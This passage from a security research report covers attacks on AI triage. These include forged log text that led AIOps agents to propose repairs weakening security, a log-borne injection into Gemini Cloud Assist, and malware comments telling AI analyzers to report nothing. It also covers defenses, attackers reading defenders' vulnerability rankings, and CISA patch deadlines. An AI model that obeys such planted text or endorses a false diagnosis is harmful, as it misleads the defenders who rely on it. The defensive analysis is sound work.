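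The earlier study is about IT operations, where agents diagnose faults such as a failing website. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security, 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sent faulty requests to three test applications so that text they had written would appear in the error records. The text gave a believable but false cause for the errors and proposed a repair that would weaken security, such as reverting a program to an old version with known flaws. The errors also set off the alert that called in the agent.

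The agents, running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, proposed the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials, though GPT-4.1 was somewhat harder to fool. They often added correct details about the system to the false diagnosis, which made it more convincing to anyone checking the report. Ordinary prompt injections with the same goal never worked. In just over half of those runs, the agent identified the text as an attack and suggested countermeasures, so a clumsy attempt can raise an alert's priority. These results agree with the Watchtower result, in which commands failed but text that looked like part of the defender's own records succeeded.

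Pasquini and colleagues blocked every attack with a program that cleans the records before the agent sees them. Before deployment, the program sends requests containing a marker word to the application, finds where the marker appears in the logs, and builds templates for those entries. In use, it replaces whatever a visitor wrote in those places with a neutral name such as "User 12", always using the same name for the same text. The agents still diagnosed real faults about as well with the cleaned records, because a visitor's exact words rarely explain why a server is failing.

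The researchers expect their attack to work on AI tools for security operations too, but their defense may be harder to apply there. The text a visitor sends is often the best evidence of an attempted break-in. Once software replaces that text with a label, a request containing a database attack looks like any other request. A security team could hide usernames and browser names from the model without losing much evidence, but not the whole request.

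### Newer models and a commercial product

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested forged structure on later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by imitating the characters that separate one piece of data from the next. Removing these characters from untrusted text lowered the attacks' success rate but made the agents much less useful, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. The tests covered agents in general, not alert triage. The Claude 4.6 models tested in LogJack are newer than GPT-4o and were far more resistant, but neither study covers models released in the second half of 2026. The Claude results suggest that current models would do better than GPT-4o mini did, though a well-made false explanation might still mislead them.

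A flaw of this kind has also appeared in a product released to customers, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarizes log entries for people who manage cloud systems. The security company Tenable reported in *The Trifecta* that an outsider could get a prompt injection into the assistant through the logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*, the researchers put the text in the browser-name field of a request to a mock victim's cloud service, and the assistant processed it when a user asked for an explanation of the log. Tenable noted that the user could see the planted text only by opening the entry's details.

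The test was a demonstration by researchers, and Google has fixed the flaw. The researchers tried to turn the assistant against its user, for example to steal data, not to make a threat look harmless. Still, the test showed that a stranger's log entry could reach the model in a commercial product, which the laboratory studies had only assumed.

### Malware with messages for AI analyzers

Malware authors have also begun to write text aimed at language models. Security companies pass the text inside suspicious files to these models, which explain what a file does or judge whether it is malicious. Malware authors can add a message for the model with little effort, because a file can contain notes that have no effect when it runs.

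An early example appeared on VirusTotal in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a half-finished program that contained a command to report no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command. The programmer's motive is unknown.

Later samples came from real operations. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, an analysis for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) traced the method through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. One family, which gives attackers remote control of a machine, includes a note describing its script as harmless arithmetic. Fetterman found the same note, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four authors.

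In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. This is the clearest measurement of the effect of text that real malware authors use, and it is lower than the Watchtower's worst figures but still substantial. Talos tested only whether the model's analysis changed, and a file that misleads a model may still set off other detection tools, so 35% is not the chance that the malware gets through.

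Other attackers try to stop the AI from giving any answer. ESET found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script was a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. ESET did not report that this ever worked. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) covers spyware with similar content and notes that the trick can disrupt poorly built systems that rely on a language model first. Ordinary detection rules still catch the file. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that researchers linked to North Korea. Its planted text was meant to make the AI analysis show errors (Fadilpašić, 2026).

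When the model refuses or returns an error, the file's rank depends on how the software handles the missing verdict. If the software treats it as "nothing found", the file drops down the queue, and the attacker has suppressed a threat without persuading the model of anything. If the software sends every failure to a person, the file moves up. An attacker could then crowd out other alerts by sending many such files to use up analysts' time, though the published cases do not include an attempt to do this.

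Public code libraries have similar cases. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a package in npm, the main library of JavaScript code, that imitated a popular programming tool and contained text assuring AI scanners that the code was legitimate. The package appeared in February 2024 and was still available in December 2025, with 18,988 downloads. This does not show that the text fooled a scanner, because npm could have left the package up for other reasons. The security company Koi, which discovered the text, says its own system flagged it. ESET also describes a package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can read at once before it reached the malicious part.

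Fetterman points out that the messages have to be readable for a model to follow them, so a defender can always search for them. Harmless software has little reason to tell an AI analyzer that it is harmless, so such a message is good evidence of malware. Talos now looks for these messages to find new samples. Searching works less well in logs, where a false note in the style of the security team is harder to tell from a real one.

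Sandle (2026), in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*, also reports on attacks that make AI tools with the ability to open and run files execute the malware the tools are inspecting.

### Keeping track of who wrote what

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that software record the source of every field and keep that record with the text all the way to the analyst's screen. Manivannan and Alharthi propose dividing each log entry into what the cloud provider recorded and what the client supplied. The software would shorten the client's part, neutralize special characters and tell the model to treat it as data. It would group events using only the provider's part. Their prototype follows only this last rule, and they consider the others necessary before anyone uses such a system in production.

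Labels inside the text are not enough protection. In the Watchtower experiment, marking fields hardly reduced the success of attacks that forged the log's structure, and an attacker who can imitate the end of a log entry can also imitate a label. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers in that study fixed this by having the software tie each piece of returned data to the request that fetched it, ignoring any statement of origin in the data itself. This protects the label, but the model still reads the client's text and may be misled by it.

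### Evidence for a harmless verdict

Pandey and Bhujang also want the model to name the fields that support its verdict whenever it calls an alert harmless. This would help only if the software also recorded where each field came from. In LogJack, Mistral's Devstral 2 justified a harmful command by explaining that the logs documented the solution. The logs did say so, but the attacker had written that text. If the software accepts only fields that the visitor could not write, such as the server's reply or the account's login history, it can reject that kind of support without asking a model.

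A strict version of this rule would leave many harmless alerts open. In the mail login example, the harmless verdict rested mostly on the absence of suspicious signs, such as failed logins or outside addresses. The verdict was right, but a careful intruder with a stolen password could produce the same records. Closing alerts whenever there is no proof of an attack makes it easier for intruders who leave little evidence to go unnoticed. Analysts would therefore have to decide how much missing evidence to accept, and for which accounts.

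### Human review before an alert is dropped

For serious alerts, Pandey and Bhujang recommend treating the model's output as advice and requiring human review before anyone cancels an escalation. ESET recommends that no single language model be able to declare code safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks. Neither proposal has been tested against planted text.

Reviewers need to see the original entry. A person who reads only the model's summary will miss whatever it leaves out, and in the Gemini case the planted text was visible only after an extra click. If a model marks 900 of 1,000 daily alerts as harmless and a person checks all 900, the model has saved the team no work. The team could instead check every severe alert, every harmless verdict that relied on something the visitor wrote, and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because it is the only group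 whose contents an attacker cannot predict.

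## Attackers who read the defenders' published scores and lists

Attackers can also benefit from a ranking without planting false data in it. Anyone can download EPSS scores and the KEV catalog, and many organizations use them to decide what to patch first. An attacker who reads them can guess which flaws will stay unpatched longest. If attackers then turned to those flaws, defenders' reliance on the ranking would have made it less accurate.

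The EPSS developers raised this possibility in 2019 and again in 2023, when Jacobs and colleagues wrote that attackers might conceivably start adding exploits for low-scoring flaws to their malware as more defenders put off fixing those flaws. They knew of no "actual or suggestive evidence" that this had happened. Since then, researchers have caught attackers reading defenders' data, and a journalist has argued that ransomware gangs choose which flaws to exploit from the KEV list. Neither shows that attackers choose flaws because they have low EPSS scores.

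### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists have studied similar situations since at least 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published *Adversarial Classification*. They treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer alters a message to get past the filter, but each change reduces the spammer's gain. The researchers worked out the spammer's best response to a given filter, then built a new filter designed for that response. In their tests, the new filter did much better than one trained in the usual way.

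*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the designer of a rule reveals it first, and that people then alter their own data whenever a better result is worth the effort. The rule that best fits past data may therefore work poorly once people respond to it. The designer does better with a rule that relies on things that are hard to change.

In both papers, people change how something looks to the classifier. An attacker who reads EPSS can leave a flaw's data alone and simply use a different flaw. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers this case, because its theory allows a prediction to change the outcome itself, as when drivers avoid a road after a forecast of heavy traffic. If the developers keep retraining a model on data that its own predictions have influenced, each new model is

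θ(*t*+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from D(θ(*t*)).

Here θ(*t*) is the model in use in round *t*, and D(θ(*t*)) is the data the world produces while people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how wrong model θ is about case *z*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D stays the same whatever the model predicts.

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it influenced produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of loss function, repeated retraining settles on a stable model as long as the predictions affect the data weakly enough. If the effect is strong, the models may never settle. A stable model fits the behavior it causes, but it does not necessarily prevent more attacks.

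### Two flaws and one ranking

Suppose flaw A has a 20% chance of being attacked in a given month, flaw B has a 4% chance, and a model predicts both correctly. Once the scores are public, defenders patch A first and some attackers switch to B. Assume that the two chances always add up to 24%, and that the real gap between them is 16 points minus half the gap in the published scores. The developers then retrain the model on what happened and publish new scores.

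| Round | Published score of A | Published score of B | Real chance for A | Real chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | 18% | 6% |
| 3 | 18% | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| 4 | 17% | 7% | 17.5% | 6.5% |

The first published score for B is half the real chance, but the error halves with every round, and the scores settle at about 17.3% for A and 6.7% for B. A is always the more dangerous flaw, so a team that fixed A first was right to. If attackers reacted twice as strongly, the scores would never settle. They would alternate between 20% for A and 4% for B in one round and 12% for both in the next, and would always be one round out of date.

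The correction depends on sensors recording the attacks on B. Suppose all the attackers who switch to B avoid the sensors, as careful intruders can. The chance of an attack on B, as calculated from the sensor records, is still 4%, so B's score stays at 4% however often the developers retrain the model, while the real chance settles at 7.2%. The developers would not notice the error, because they test the model against records from the same sensors.

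Real scores are corrected quickly only if a KEV listing or news coverage follows the attacks. Otherwise the correction comes with the next version of the model, and versions 4 and 5 came out 15 months apart. The new model can help with similar flaws, but by then many victims of the original flaw will already have been attacked.

*The KEV gap* (2026), a study by the security company Barracuda, found that EPSS gave an early warning for about one KEV flaw in five, on average 201 days before the listing. For the others, the listing was the first solid signal. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. The median across the whole catalog is 246 days, according to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a public database page. The two medians probably differ so much because Rapid7 concentrated on newly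 published flaws, while the catalog also contains many old flaws that CISA added in bulk at the start.

A listing does not always produce a high score. About a quarter of the CISA entries that GCVE counted still scored below 10%, much as Beardsley found in January 2026.

### What happens after a flaw joins KEV

Some attackers might avoid flaws listed in KEV because defenders hurry to patch them, while others might adopt them because a listing confirms that a flaw can be exploited. The natural test is to compare the number of attacks on a flaw before and after its listing.

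Unreliable dates make this comparison difficult. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed* (2026), a study of public records about exploited flaws, found that 2,401 of its exploitation dates were the dates a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 were first detections by honeypots or similar sensors. Catalogs also list flaws in batches, as CISA did with 287 on KEV's first day in November 2021. The study had 1,041 dates that fell on these batch days, and those attacks had started earlier, often by years.

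Barracuda likewise warns that attackers may be active during a 200-day gap before a listing. A rise in recorded attacks after a listing would not prove that the listing prompted more attacks, because security companies may write a detection signature when they see the listing and then start to notice attacks already under way.

Most of the evidence that attackers follow KEV is overlap between the flaws it lists and the flaws they use. GreyNoise's *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025) found that ransomware groups had used 28% of the KEV flaws it tracked in 2024. Connor Jones of The Register, a technology news site, inferred from this that attackers actively monitor the catalog. He reasoned that it would help them because it shows which flaws have worked for others and usually links to documentation.

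That is plausible, but the overlap would exist even if no criminal had ever opened the catalog. CISA lists flaws because attackers use them, and ransomware groups are among those attackers. An easily exploited flaw in a widely used product attracts several groups independently. GreyNoise also detected attacks on 29 flaws before CISA listed them. It saw attackers exploiting one of these, in Cleo's file transfer software, in early 2024, but CISA didn't add the flaw to KEV until December, after a mass campaign had begun.

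A field in the catalog gives slightly better evidence about timing. Since October 2023, the field has recorded whether ransomware groups are known to use each flaw. GreyNoise's *Unmasking CISA's Hidden KEV Ransomware Updates* counted 59 entries that changed from "unknown" to "known" in 2025, some of them years after their listing. Ransomware use may have followed the listing in those cases, but the change only shows when CISA updated the field, and the groups may have started much earlier.

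Defenders' reactions are easier to measure. GreyNoise's *Unveiling Vulnerability Insights from the CISA KEV Catalog at BSidesLV* cites research suggesting that organizations patch flaws with the ransomware flag 2.5 times faster. Some of that difference would exist without the flag, since ransomware groups favor widely used products that companies would hurry to fix anyway. The finding still supports the first half of the feedback loop, in which published lists influence what defenders fix, but there is much weaker evidence that attackers change targets as a result.

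### Why attackers may not bother to switch

Switching to a neglected flaw takes an attacker time and money. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) treats developing an exploit as a large initial cost. It predicts that attackers who target the whole internet will use only one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. The researchers found these patterns in a large set of recorded attacks. Such an attacker cares less about a low EPSS score on an unused flaw than about having a working exploit for another one.

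Attackers also exploit old flaws. GreyNoise found that 40% of the flaws exploited in 2024 dated from 2020 or earlier, and some from the 1990s. Many organizations leave even flaws on the KEV list unpatched, so an attacker with an old exploit can still find plenty of victims.

Other attackers exploit flaws too early for any ranking to influence them. *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 CISA directive that created KEV, cites a study in which attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. They used 42% of those flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. These figures describe the first recorded use of each flaw, so mass attackers may still be slow to adopt new exploits.

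Spies who choose individual victims have the most to gain from a low-ranked flaw. They have the resources to develop an exploit for it, and they lose more if defenders notice them. Sensors are also least likely to detect these attackers, so defenders can conclude little about them from a lack of detected attacks.

A ranking based on current attacks would give attackers a different opportunity. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) argues that KEV entries practically never disappear, so the list keeps growing after attackers have moved on. The company sells a live tracker that rates Log4Shell at 3 out of 10, despite its CVSS score of 10, because most of those still scanning for it are probably harmless. This saves defenders work now, but if many teams stopped fixing a flaw whenever attacks declined, attackers could return to it later and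 find machines still vulnerable. Keeping old entries on KEV protects against that but makes the list longer.

### North Korean operators who looked themselves up

The best evidence of attackers reading defenders' data comes from Validin, a company that runs a searchable database of domain names and servers. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion analyzed its records with SentinelLABS, the research unit of SentinelOne, in *Contagious Interview* (2025). On March 11, 2025, Validin published a post about servers used by Lazarus, a suspected North Korean hacking group. Within about 24 hours, the operators of a related campaign, which tricks job seekers in the cryptocurrency industry into installing malware, began opening free accounts on Validin.

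Validin blocked the accounts about 15 minutes after the first registration. The operators came back with different email addresses, and the researchers left one account open to watch it. They recorded 57 different search terms. Most had so far appeared only in a public list of Lazarus-linked domains and addresses kept by Maltrail, an open-source security project. The operators sometimes searched for an entry less than an hour after it appeared there.

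The operators learned how defenders could find their websites but did little about it. After searching for a title that several of the sites shared, they changed it on one site and left it on another. When service providers shut sites down, the operators quickly set up new ones. Logs they left exposed showed more than 230 victims between January and March 2025. Milenkoski and colleagues suggest that replacing sites was more efficient than hiding them. The researchers also point to North Korea's revenue quotas, which may encourage operators to protect only their own sites.

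The operators also looked up domain names before buying them. The researchers considered it highly likely that the operators wanted to avoid names already reported as malicious. This is the feedback loop in a live operation, and it suppresses threats without any false data, because an alert about an unreported domain has less evidence behind it and will usually rank lower.

The report is weaker evidence about software flaws than about domains. A new domain costs little and takes minutes to register, while a new exploit can take weeks of skilled work, so a group that checks domains might not switch to different flaws in response to published rankings. The report also covers only one campaign, although SentinelLABS has seen other North Korean groups show interest in threat intelligence.

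### Deadlines that attackers can look up

In June 2026 the US government tied patching deadlines directly to public information about flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a compulsory directive to civilian federal agencies, sets deadlines based on public exposure, KEV status, automation and the attacker's degree of control. EPSS and CVSS scores do not affect the deadlines. CISA (2026) described the aim as fixing high-risk flaws rapidly "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities".

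The table arranges the 16 possible outcomes given in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
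| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |

"Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Investigation" means the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every CVE. Outsiders can often answer the fourth, about exposure, by scanning the internet. An attacker can therefore work out roughly how long an agency may leave a given flaw open, which is more precise information than an EPSS score provides.

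The table gives attackers a reason to keep a flaw out of KEV, but the benefit varies. If a flaw can be automated and gives total control of an exposed machine, the agency has three days to fix it whether or not it is listed. If attackers cannot automate the flaw and it is on an internal machine, the agency can wait until the next upgrade unless the flaw is listed, in which case it has 14 days. Intruders who use an unlisted flaw also avoid the mandatory search for signs of a break-in, which only listed flaws trigger. These benefits go to intruders who attack quietly, since widespread attacks tend to attract CISA's attention.

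A low EPSS score might make the deferred flaws look more useful to attackers than they are. An outsider cannot reach the machine directly and so first needs another way into the network, and exposed flaws that could provide one have shorter deadlines. The attacker also has to carry out at least part of the attack by hand. This fits the advice in *Strategic Classification* to rely on things that are hard to change, because an attacker who wants a longer deadline has to accept a less convenient target.

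The automation question is the weakest part of this argument. CERT/CC defines a flaw as automatable if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it. AI agents are automating more of those steps, as the FORGE experiment suggested. A flaw that CISA correctly labeled as not automatable may later become automatable, and agencies would keep deferring it until somebody revised the label.

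The directive rewards agencies for taking machines off the public internet. According to CERT/CC's table, doing so lengthens the deadline for every flaw outside KEV. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* puts the share of flaws that would get more time at 76.7%, which is lower than the table implies. Either way, the incentive is good, because exposing fewer machines gives attackers fewer ways in. But an agency might also be tempted to record an exposed machine as internal. CISA limits this by requiring agencies to stay open to its scans and to confirm their exposed addresses every quarter.

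The deadlines can also shorten overnight if the facts change, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's summary. For the most urgent cases, the accompanying guidance recommends starting to assess a flaw within two hours of its listing, collecting evidence within a day and producing a report within 72 hours. Intruders can read that schedule too, so a listing warns them that agencies are about to start looking. They may respond by hiding evidence, but they have little time to do it.

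Nobody can yet say how attackers have responded. FedRAMP (2026), which sets security requirements for cloud services used by federal agencies, does not make its own matching rules mandatory until December 7, 2026.

### Publishing scores or keeping them secret

Defenders would have trouble keeping rankings from attackers, because a ranking is useful only if many defenders see it, and the more people see it, the harder it is to keep secret. Validin blocked the operators' accounts, but they returned within two weeks under other names. Criminals could also buy access to a commercial score through a front company or steal it from a customer.

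Keeping the scores and lists secret would also hide less from attackers than it seems to. Attackers know which flaws they are using and whether their exploits work, and they can find exploit code as easily as defenders can, so at least some of them already know much of what is on a list of exploited flaws.

Publishing changes without announcing them can favor attackers. CISA does this with KEV's ransomware field, so the only way to notice a change is to compare copies of the catalog. An attacker may have time to do that when a busy security team does not. GreyNoise created a public feed of the changes for this reason.

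Publishing scores and lists gives small organizations free rankings that they could not produce themselves. A CISA official quoted by AFCEA, an association for military and government technology, said the agency posts its directives publicly and encourages everybody to adopt them as best practice. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. Gordeychik could compare EPSS with KEV, and Koscinski and colleagues could compare four scoring systems, only because the results were available.

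Publishers can still choose what to hold back. EPSS releases its scores but not its model or sensor records. SentinelLABS published its report on the North Korean operators even though it expected them to change their methods in response, because it judged that informing the public would do more good than withholding the information. It kept other ways of tracking them private. Organizations can also keep their patching records confidential, so that attackers know the general ranking but not which machines a particular team has fixed.

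On the present evidence, the case for publishing is stronger. Published flags are associated with much faster patching, and no study has shown attackers moving to flaws because of their low scores. A further check could strengthen or overturn that judgment. Jacobs and colleagues found that version 3's forecasts for December 2022 closely matched the share of flaws that sensors then saw under attack, at both low and high scores, but version 3 was not yet public, so attackers could not have been reacting to it. The companies that hold the attack records could repeat the comparison on scores that have been public for a year or more. If attackers were moving to neglected flaws, the lowest-scoring ones would come under attack more often than forecast, at least where the sensors could see it.
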